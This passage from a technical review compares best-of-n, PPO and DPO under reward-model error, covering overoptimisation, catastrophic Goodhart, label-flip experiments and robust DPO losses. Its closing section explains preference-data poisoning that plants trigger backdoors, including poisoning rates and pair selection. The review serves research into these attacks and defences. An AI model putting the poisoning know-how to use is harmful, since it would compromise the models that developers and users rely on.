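Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove under strong assumptions that best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum, the policy with the highest expected reward within a given KL divergence of the reference. Their language model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and the reward of a response is the sum of fixed rewards for its tokens. They allow a KL divergence of δ per token and set n = e^(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero.

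The total divergence may not go to zero, and n grows very quickly with response length. With δ = 0.11, n is 3 for a response of 10 tokens and about 60,000 for one of 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies numerically, using random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, and found that the KL divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000.

The theorem does not distinguish a proxy reward from a gold reward, but in its proof the mix of tokens in the responses converges to the same limit under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. If the true reward is also a sum over tokens, both methods therefore end up with the same true reward per token. In this simple model, they are equally robust to a wrong reward at the same KL divergence.

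The equivalence can fail when a few responses have extreme scores. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores all responses correctly except for 0.1% of them, which have a true reward of 0 but receive a score s above 1. The table shows the share of good responses (those with a true reward of 1) under each method, using the exact optimum for reinforcement learning.

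| Method | s = 1.1 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 34% |
| Best-of-64 | 94% | 94% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 45% | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 93% | almost 0% |

Best-of-n fails when n is large enough for a worthless text that outscores the good ones to appear among the samples, and the size of its lead makes no difference. Reinforcement learning multiplies each text's probability by e^(score/β), so the size of the score matters a great deal. The two methods still differ when their KL divergence from the reference is the same. Best-of-64 is 2.3 nats from the reference here (ties between scores keep it below the formula's 3.17). With s = 5, the reinforcement learning optimum at that distance returns a good response only 18% of the time and a worthless, high-scoring one 42% of the time.

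For DPO, the result depends on how the experimenter relabels the pairs. If the labels are drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, then with ample data and good coverage DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, including the reward model's error. If the higher-scoring response is always labelled the winner, the worthless texts win every comparison with other kinds of response, and the DPO loss keeps falling as their implicit reward grows, however large it gets. But only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs would contain one of these texts, so the model might learn little about them in a short training run.

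### Heavy-tailed errors

Some error distributions produce scores far more extreme than 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty offers no reliable protection against heavy-tailed error. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit exceeds the target. One such policy raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which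 the probability of those responses rose.

The following example uses c = 10:

| Chance of a score above x | Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−x) (light-tailed) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−x) (light-tailed) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

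With the heavy tail, raising the threshold allows the same gain in proxy reward with a KL divergence near zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence that small keeps its average near the reference policy's level. A developer would see a large rise in the proxy reward and almost no drift from the reference policy, although the answers were no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

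The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO will find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, so the usual KL-penalised objective has no finite maximum. Kwa and colleagues expect training to more often increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve the true reward. Bounding the reward, for example by clipping scores, rules out the problem. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, clipping hides the difference between large and enormous gains.

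Best-of-n can't reproduce this construction at any practical n, because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than n, and the first row of the table makes the extreme responses ten million times as likely. But it can still lose its gains as n grows. Kwa and colleagues analyse a similar procedure that samples only responses with scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's level. Best-of-n with a large n should behave similarly, because the winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of scores. The extra samples would then be wasted, but the answers would be no worse on average than the reference policy's.

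Light-tailed error is much less harmful if it is independent of the true reward. Reinforcement learning weights a response by e^((true reward + error)/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Lowering β therefore keeps raising the average true reward, without limit if the true reward has no upper bound. The threshold procedure has a similar guarantee for errors with tails somewhat lighter than exponential.

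Without independence, light tails are not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but high thresholds select almost entirely from the noisy middle band. The average true reward then approaches 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the band.)

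Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in their 2024 tests. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. A stronger search might find worse cases. They think dependence between error and true reward is a more likely explanation than heavy tails for the overoptimisation that Leo Gao and colleagues measured in 2023.

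### Ordinary errors and large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much harm reward model errors of a given average size can do. They assume bounded rewards, which excludes heavy tails. They define ε² as the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. They also define a coverage coefficient C for a target policy π, the good policy that the method tries to match. C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π. If the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time and the target is the same policy restricted to correct answers, C is 100.

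They first prove a limit on every method that works by sampling from the reference policy and scoring the results. For any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there is a problem on which the method falls short of the target's true reward by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

When good responses make up only 1/C of the reference policy's output, the reward model's errors on them can be √C times larger than ε without raising the average squared error above ε². More computation can't correct these errors, because the scores don't contain the missing information. With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

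For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R_max × C × log(R_max/ε) / n + √n × ε

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term is the risk that no good response is among the n samples, and it falls as n grows. The second is the risk of selecting a response because of an error in its score, and it rises. The table takes R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01 and leaves out the constant and the logarithm, so it gives the shape of the bound and not a forecast.

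| n | C/n | √n × ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second term arises because best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses it returns is therefore at most √n × ε. Errors of about this size can occur. Suppose a worthless kind of response has probability 1/n and the reward model gives it the top score of 1, while scoring everything else correctly. The average squared error is 1/n, yet best-of-n returns a worthless response about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that for every n above a constant, some problem with good coverage produces a shortfall of √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors.

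These are worst-case results, so an imperfect reward model does not necessarily become harmful at large n. Halving every score, for example, creates a large squared error but doesn't change what best-of-n returns. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may make their bounds conservative.

Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can fall short of what is achievable. In such cases, its guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best achievable shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces best-of-n's guaranteed shortfall by a factor of only 100. Best-of-n matches the faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) is not much greater than its average. This condition holds on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong and the target is the reference policy restricted to right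 answers.

### Separating computation from selection pressure

In best-of-n, a larger n both finds more good responses and puts more pressure on the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy

π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws n responses to estimate λ. It then goes through candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, max(0, (score − λ)/β). It returns the first one accepted, or an ordinary sample if it accepts none.

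Weights rise only linearly with the score, so a rare response with a high score stays rare. In the earlier example with 0.1% worthless texts, the ideal version with β = 0.05 returns a good response 99% of the time when s = 1.1 and 91% when s = 5, compared with only 37% for best-of-1,000. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to the ideal version.

For n above roughly R_max/β, the shortfall is at most a constant times (√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β). Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C × ε, which matches the lower bound apart from the constant. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.03 before constants, compared with 0.19 for best-of-n at its ideal n. Performance can still fall as n grows, but not below the guarantee. In practice, β is harder to choose because C and ε are usually unknown.

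The pessimistic policy comes from penalising the chi-squared divergence from the reference, which grows with the square of π(y)/π_ref(y), whereas KL uses its logarithm. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a KL-regularised policy can fail to meet the same guarantee whatever the value of β. PPO's objective is KL-regularised, so it has the same problem. A chi-squared penalty can also be used during training.

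A simpler modification is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. As n grows with T fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the reinforcement learning optimum with β = T. It should therefore become sensitive to how high the extreme scores are, whereas ordinary best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank.

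### A perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

The results so far concern the policy that a method would reach with enough training or samples. PPO and its relatives approach that policy in small steps, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the reward model affects how fast they learn. The paper defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the sample with the highest true reward.

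Policy-gradient training also needs the scores to differ, because the gradient almost vanishes if likely responses have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the initial policy's responses, averaged over prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

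They then construct two extreme reward models for a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable parameter. The first ranks all responses correctly but gives the likely ones almost identical scores, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The second scores one good response much higher than the rest, and training with it raises the true reward quickly, even if it ranks all the other responses backwards. In that case, best-of-n with the second model would return the good response if it were among the samples and the worst sample otherwise. Switching from the second model to the first would therefore make best-of-n optimal but nearly stop policy-gradient training.

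In 2025, Razin and colleagues found a milder form of this effect when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. One proxy ranked responses in the same order as the gold reward but compressed the differences between scores, and its variance was 0.11. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with this proxy than with less accurate ones, including one that had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs from the initial policy correctly. Across the reward models tested, the gain in true reward after one pass over the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses.

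The main advantage of the less accurate proxies was that they raised the true reward faster. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did under the gold reward, and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. A reward model with widely spread scores may therefore be the better choice for a short PPO run, but its ranking errors have more time to do harm in a long one.

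## Experiments that flip preference labels

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, random label flips harm PPO and DPO equally. Real preference datasets are small enough that the harm can differ. To measure the difference, an experimenter flips a random share of the training labels, trains a model with each method on the altered data, and tests each model on unaltered pairs.

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), Kong, Xu and colleagues flipped between 10 and 40% of the training labels in Golden HH, a variant of a collection of helpful and harmless conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They trained Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,066 pairs and tested it on 654. The table gives what they call reward accuracy, in per cent. cDPO is conservative DPO, and rDPO uses the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.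 cPPO and rPPO train the reward model with the same two losses before running ordinary PPO.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% | Standard deviation at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.53 | 82.62 | 68.50 | 53.15 | 2.60 |
| SLiC | 96.70 | 87.75 | 76.17 | 58.59 | 8.02 |
| IPO | 98.07 | 92.73 | 79.17 | 61.64 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 96.64 | 92.71 | 90.21 | 86.29 | 0.77 |
| cDPO | 96.04 | 90.85 | 83.23 | 65.60 | 1.64 |
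| cPPO | 96.18 | 93.63 | 90.62 | 88.02 | 5.89 |
| rDPO | 96.65 | 95.22 | 93.90 | 90.45 | 1.92 |
| rPPO | 95.92 | 93.73 | 92.05 | 90.62 | 5.29 |

As the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 40%, DPO loses 39 points, SLiC 38, IPO 36 and PPO only 10. PPO appears to beat IPO and SLiC only at the higher flip rates, since both score at least as well as PPO at 10%. The main results include no run on unflipped labels, so they don't show how far each method fell from its clean result. They also leave out best-of-n.

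### One name for two measures

The PPO and DPO figures measure different things. For PPO, reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. This doesn't depend on the trained policy, so the PPO row would be the same without any PPO training, and it applies equally to a best-of-n system that uses the same reward model.

For DPO, IPO and SLiC, Kong and colleagues define reward accuracy as how often the policy's own answers beat the chosen responses in the test set. They don't name a judge, and the numbers fit this definition badly. By this definition, IPO's answers would have beaten the chosen responses 98% of the time with 10% of labels flipped. DPO's answers would still have been slightly better than the chosen responses with 40% flipped, which would hardly count as a failure. The figures look more like the share of test pairs in which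 the implicit reward favours the chosen response. The paper cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for its measure, and they use both quantities.

On that reading, the table compares two models that rank pairs, trained on the same labels with the same form of loss. DPO's scores are then close to what memorisation would produce. If similar pairs have the same true order, a model that copied the label of the most similar training pair would score 90, 80, 70 and 60% at the four flip rates. DPO scored 93, 83, 69 and 53%. The reward model still ranked 86% of pairs correctly when 40% of its labels were wrong, so it must have averaged over many pairs. This would agree with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that reward models underfit their labels in practice, although the experiment doesn't test the cause.

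### How a corrected loss closes the gap

With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO scores 90.45% and rPPO 90.62%. Correcting the loss raises DPO's score by 37 points and PPO's by 4, which removes nearly all of the 33-point gap between them. DPO's implicit reward can evidently learn the correct order from these labels. Online sampling can't explain the gap, because the PPO figures come from the reward model alone. The most likely cause is how the plain DPO loss responds to flipped labels in a finite dataset.

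Repairing the labels has a similar effect. PerpCorrect, Kong and colleagues' method, first trains a copy of the model on about 50 clean pairs, then looks for training pairs whose chosen response is much less probable under this copy than the rejected one. It adds the clearest cases to the copy's training data, correcting their labels where necessary. After several rounds, it swaps the labels that still look wrong. When 40% of labels had been flipped, accuracy after the repair is 94.92% for DPO, 94.61% for SLiC, 97.56% for IPO and 93.17% for PPO, so PPO no longer has an advantage. The repair roughly doubles the training time and depends on the clean pairs. With 10 of them instead of 50, DPO's accuracy was 81% instead of 95%.

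Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO's corrected loss gives each pair a gradient weight equal to DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Conservative DPO's weight equals DPO's minus ε. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped, the rest all favour the better response, and the model's implicit reward for that response is already 2 higher than for the worse one. The average pull towards the better response is then 0.8 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair minus 0.2 times the weight of a flipped one.

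| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.12 | none present | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

Under plain DPO, the flipped labels outweigh the correct ones at this gap, so training narrows it. Conservative DPO narrows it faster. This moves the optimum further from the true value, but smaller gaps may also limit how much the model memorises individual labels. On Golden HH, conservative DPO beat plain DPO at every flip rate. With rDPO, the average gradient is exactly the one clean labels would give.

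This correction puts more weight on flipped labels as well as correct ones, and relies on most labels being correct. The weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when 40% of labels are flipped. Training therefore keeps widening the gap in the wrong direction even after the policy has memorised a flipped pair. This may be why rDPO can be unstable at high flip rates. When Kong and colleagues trained phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on Golden HH with 40% flips, rDPO averaged 84.55% with a standard deviation of 7.82 points.

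On OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations in 35 languages, the same model scored lower with rDPO's correction than with plain DPO at every flip rate, with 63.95% against 66.94% at 10% flips and 45.20% against 52.42% at 40%. The paper reports no PPO runs on OASST1 or with phi-2, so it compares PPO with DPO on only one model and one dataset.

The correction also needs a flip rate, which a developer with an ordinary dataset rarely knows. On Anthropic's original dialogues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. At that rate, with Llama-2-7B, rDPO's improvement in win rate over the SFT model was 51.20%, compared with 45.78% for DPO and 39.16% for conservative DPO. The rate that works best on held-out data may not be the true share of wrong labels.

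### Scores of the trained policies

In the same 2024 paper, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained PPO and DPO on the same flipped labels and scored the final policies by a known true reward. The Golden HH results lack this comparison. The policy, GPT-2 Large (under a billion parameters), had to continue a film review from its first 20 tokens so that the result was positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training and flipped 40% of the labels.

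| Labels and loss | Direct training (DPO family) | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

SLiC scored 0.90 and IPO 0.82. The scores are spread almost exactly as they would be if each review were rated either positive or not, so each average is close to the share of positive reviews. About 12% of DPO's reviews and 22% of PPO's were not positive.

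This order is the reverse of the one on Golden HH, and DPO stays ahead when both methods use the corrected loss, but the difference is not reliable. DPO's score was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 (below PPO's score) and 0.88 from 600 onwards, and the paper gives only one score for PPO. The reported standard deviations measure variation among reviews, not among training runs. The experimenters also didn't match the two policies' distances from the reference, so one may have scored lower because it had moved too far or not far enough.

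The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a reward model can rank most test pairs correctly and still lead PPO to poor answers. In both, corrected losses prevent much of the damage that flipped labels do to DPO, without a switch to PPO.

Other reward models may not withstand flips as well as the one on Golden HH did. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, a separate set of test pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked correctly.

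| Training data | Test data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | same source | 68.05 | 66.47 | 59.99 |
| Anthropic HH | RewardBench | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| UltraFeedback | same source | 72.60 | 67.26 | 62.60 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.76 | 70.19 | 66.53 |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.85 | 69.41 | 60.60 |

With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy is between 60 and 67%, compared with 86% on Golden HH. The carefully curated Skywork data gave the best reward model without added flips, but the worst on RewardBench with 40% flipped. The size of the drop thus depends heavily on the dataset, so results from a single dataset can't establish that reward models are robust. The corrected loss again became unreliable at the highest flip rate. Averaged over the five tests, it raised accuracy from 67.82 to 70.00% with 20% of labels flipped, but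 lowered it slightly, from 62.83 to 62.31%, with 40% flipped.

Zhang and colleagues also scored DPO policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to the dataset's example answers, counting ties as half. With 20% flips, the win rate fell from 86.0 to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0 to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. These losses are far smaller than the 10 points of reward accuracy that DPO lost on Golden HH when flips rose from 10 to 20%. A method may lose much of its ability to rank fixed pairs before its own answers become much worse. The paper also uses PPO with several reward models but doesn't compare the resulting policies with DPO's.

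No published experiment appears to have used the same flipped labels for PPO, DPO and best-of-n and scored the answers of all three. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in their experiment but did not test DPO. Ranking the three methods by robustness to label flips would therefore require combining results from different models, datasets and measures.

### Newer robust versions of DPO

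Most work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to make DPO more robust instead of comparing it with PPO. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose one loss for both DPO and reward models. If Δ is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, explicit or implicit, the loss is

−log((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)), with a = ε/(1 − ε)

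Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of the flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same expression in 2024 but did not use it because its average over random flips does not equal the clean DPO loss. Its optimum is still correct with enough data and the right ε. In the earlier example with 20% flips and a gap of 2, its weight is 0.09 for a correct label and 0.23 for a flipped one. The ratio is the same as in rDPO, but both weights go to zero as the gap grows, so a label that the model strongly contradicts has little influence.

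Wang and colleagues prove that if annotators always prefer the better response, assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, so developers would not need to estimate it exactly. In the earlier two-response case, with a true preference rate of 90% and 20% flips, assuming 25% flips gives a fitted preference of 98%, and assuming 26% or more makes the ideal reward gap infinite. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore safe only where honest disagreement is rare. Wang and colleagues also report that their losses outperform earlier methods for both DPO and reward models.

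Another approach does without a flip rate but asks for more information about each pair. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, start from an estimated probability q that one response is better than the other. They train against the least favourable probability within

q ± √(ρ × q(1 − q))

where ρ sets how much error to allow. For ρ = 0.04, a pair with q = 0.5 can shift by 0.10 and one with q = 0.95 by 0.04. This discourages confidence on doubtful pairs. But if every label is simply chosen or rejected, q is 0 or 1, the allowed shift is zero and the method reduces to DPO. It can help with a flipped label only if the annotator's probabilities show some doubt about it.

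Several other methods estimate which pairs are less reliable. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a second network to assign weights to pairs. On Anthropic's dialogues, the weights of clean and flipped pairs differed clearly at lower flip rates but were hard to tell apart when 40% of labels were flipped. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts the margin that training aims for and includes tests with 10% and 20% of labels flipped. Its method takes 0.7% more training time than DPO.

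*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the label noise more realistic. It uses a randomly initialised model to calculate a flip probability from the features of each pair, then flips the pairs whose probability exceeds a threshold. Because the flips are concentrated in particular kinds of pair, a single flip rate for the whole dataset does not describe them.

The drop in performance under noise is a poor measure of these methods, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows. It compares policies trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on clean ones. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30%, so flips do worsen its final answers. The reweighted method's win rate rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. A method that removed every injected flip should only match clean DPO, at about 50%. The gain beyond that probably has another source,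 perhaps errors already present in the original labels or a different degree of regularisation.

### Noise in the reward of online training

When a program checks the answers, GRPO has no preference labels to flip, and the closest equivalent is a checker that sometimes returns the wrong result. Suppose the checker errs at random on 20% of answers, and half of the model's answers to a prompt are correct. In a large group, the average advantage that GRPO gives a correct answer over a wrong one then falls from 2.0 to 1.2. If only 10% of answers are correct, it falls from 3.3 to 1.4, so random errors reduce this gap proportionally more on hard prompts.

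The average update still points in the right direction, but small groups add more noise. A group of eight wrong answers normally has no effect on the policy because all its rewards are equal. With a 20% error rate, the checker passes at least one of them 83% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces a wrong answer. These updates have no consistent direction and tend to cancel out over many groups.

Random errors in GRPO's rewards cancel because the checker makes a fresh error each time. A flipped label in a DPO dataset is the same on every pass over the data, so the policy can memorise it. A reward model trained on flipped labels also makes persistent errors, since it gives the same text the same score whenever the policy produces it. An experiment that adds fresh random noise to GRPO's rewards therefore provides little evidence about how flipped preferences would affect PPO.

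### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips are unrelated to the content of the responses. Unreliable human and model judges, however, tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and collecting more labels from them doesn't average those mistakes away. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied these repeated mistakes by using small language models to supervise larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters.

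A small model wrote the example answers for a larger model's SFT, and a classifier built from the same small model judged pairs of responses. In each round, the larger model generated new responses, the classifier compared them, and DPO trained on the most confident 15% of the classifier's judgements. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and instruction following. SFT still worked fairly well, with the larger model outperforming the small one. DPO then added little or nothing and sometimes reduced performance.

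The experimenters also tried losses designed for noisy labels. The table gives the percentage of math problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved when supervised by a 2-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
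| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

rDPO, the best of the plain and corrected losses on Golden HH at high flip rates, finished last here. Its correction assumes that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs. If a weak judge consistently prefers one kind of wrong answer, most labels on such pairs are wrong, and the larger weights in rDPO teach the mistake faster.

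The small model's comparisons were still useful, since iterative label refinement, the alternative that Ye and colleagues propose, also relied on judgements from the small model and improved the larger one. The method trains two models on separate halves of the example answers and has each write new answers to the other half's prompts. The small model compares the old and new answers, and each round replaces up to 15% of the examples. A fresh model is then trained on the revised set with SFT. A wrong judgement can put a bad example into the data, but the policy doesn't train directly on the difference between two responses.

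With a perfect judge, DPO worked best with a small β, which let the policy move far enough to unlearn errors from SFT. With the weak judge, a small β made the answers worse, and a β large enough to prevent this left the policy close to its flawed starting point. Experiments with random flips do not reveal this dilemma if they start from a sound reference policy. Memorisation is a less likely explanation here than on Golden HH, because each round used new responses and the learning rate for DPO was 300 times lower.

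A smaller study used recruited workers, who had one to two minutes to write each example answer and up to a minute for each comparison. In two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO improved slowly with a large β and levelled off with a small one, while label refinement improved more. These results resembled the simulations with poor examples and reliable comparisons, probably because people can compare everyday answers quite well even when rushed.

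Ye and colleagues did not run PPO and leave open whether it would do better.

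## Experiments that poison preference data on purpose

An attacker who supplies preference data can choose which labels to corrupt, whereas a weak judge's repeated mistakes are accidental. The attacker can also tie the corruption to a trigger, which is a word or phrase in the prompt. Usually the aim is to create a backdoor, so that the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers plant backdoors in their own models to test how well training methods resist them.

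A small number of flipped labels does far more damage when they all fall on prompts that contain a trigger. In the earlier two-response case, annotators favour the better response in 90% of comparisons. Flipping 4% of all labels at random lowers that rate only to 86.8%. If triggered prompts make up 4% of the data and an attacker flips all their labels instead, the rate falls to 10% on those prompts and stays at 90% everywhere else. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, PPO and DPO would both learn this reversal, whether triggered prompts made up 4% of the data or 0.04%. The share an attacker needs therefore depends on the limits of the training run, such as its length and its base model.

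### Where the 0.5% and the 4% come from

A widely repeated claim from *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is that an attacker can plant a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, but needs to poison at least 4% against PPO. The researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on 42,537 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs.

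The PPO figure comes from an earlier study, Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), which used the same dataset and randomly chosen pairs. Rando and Tramèr themselves put the threshold at about 5% for one pass of PPO, but found that 3% was enough for a weaker backdoor with two passes.

The 0.5% for DPO applies only to pairs selected for their influence on the model. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made the answers after five passes over the data, as scored by a reward model trained on clean labels. A score near zero means the trigger had almost no effect.

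| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs at random had almost no effect on DPO. Poisoning the same share of selected pairs had a clear effect, but on Mistral and Gemma it was only about half that of 4% random poisoning. On Llama 2, the two matched when GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.42 and 3.43. By the reward model's scores, selected poisoning had to reach 1% to roughly match or exceed 4% random poisoning on all three models. Selection therefore reduced the number of pairs needed by a factor of about four, not the eight suggested by the headline figures.

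Training length also matters. After two passes, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs scored 0.78 on Llama 2 and 0.29 on Mistral, where poisoning random pairs scored slightly higher, at 0.35. Only Gemma already had a strong backdoor, at 2.65. The headline comparison is therefore between DPO with selected poisoned pairs and up to five passes, and PPO with random poisoned pairs and a single pass.

In an appendix, Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO under matched conditions. They poisoned 10% of the pairs at random and used β = 0.1 for both methods. DPO trained for two passes, while the PPO pipeline had one pass for the reward model and one for the policy. The two methods behaved similarly. In their discussion, they conclude that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning, since both became vulnerable at around 4 to 5%.

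This is better evidence than the headline, but a 10% poisoning rate is poorly suited to showing a difference between the methods. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning beyond 5% brought diminishing returns against the reward model, so both methods may have been close to the maximum effect. A difference would be easier to see at 1 to 4%, where random poisoning only partly succeeds. The test also didn't match the two policies' distances from the reference policy.

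### Does selection pay less against PPO?

Defenders of the claim can reply that DPO and PPO differ in how much an attacker gains by selecting which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that selecting pairs by reward gap didn't help in the earlier PPO study, and suggest that PPO's two-stage structure may protect it against efficient attacks. If so, a capable attacker would have an advantage against DPO but not PPO, even though the two are equally robust to random poisoning.

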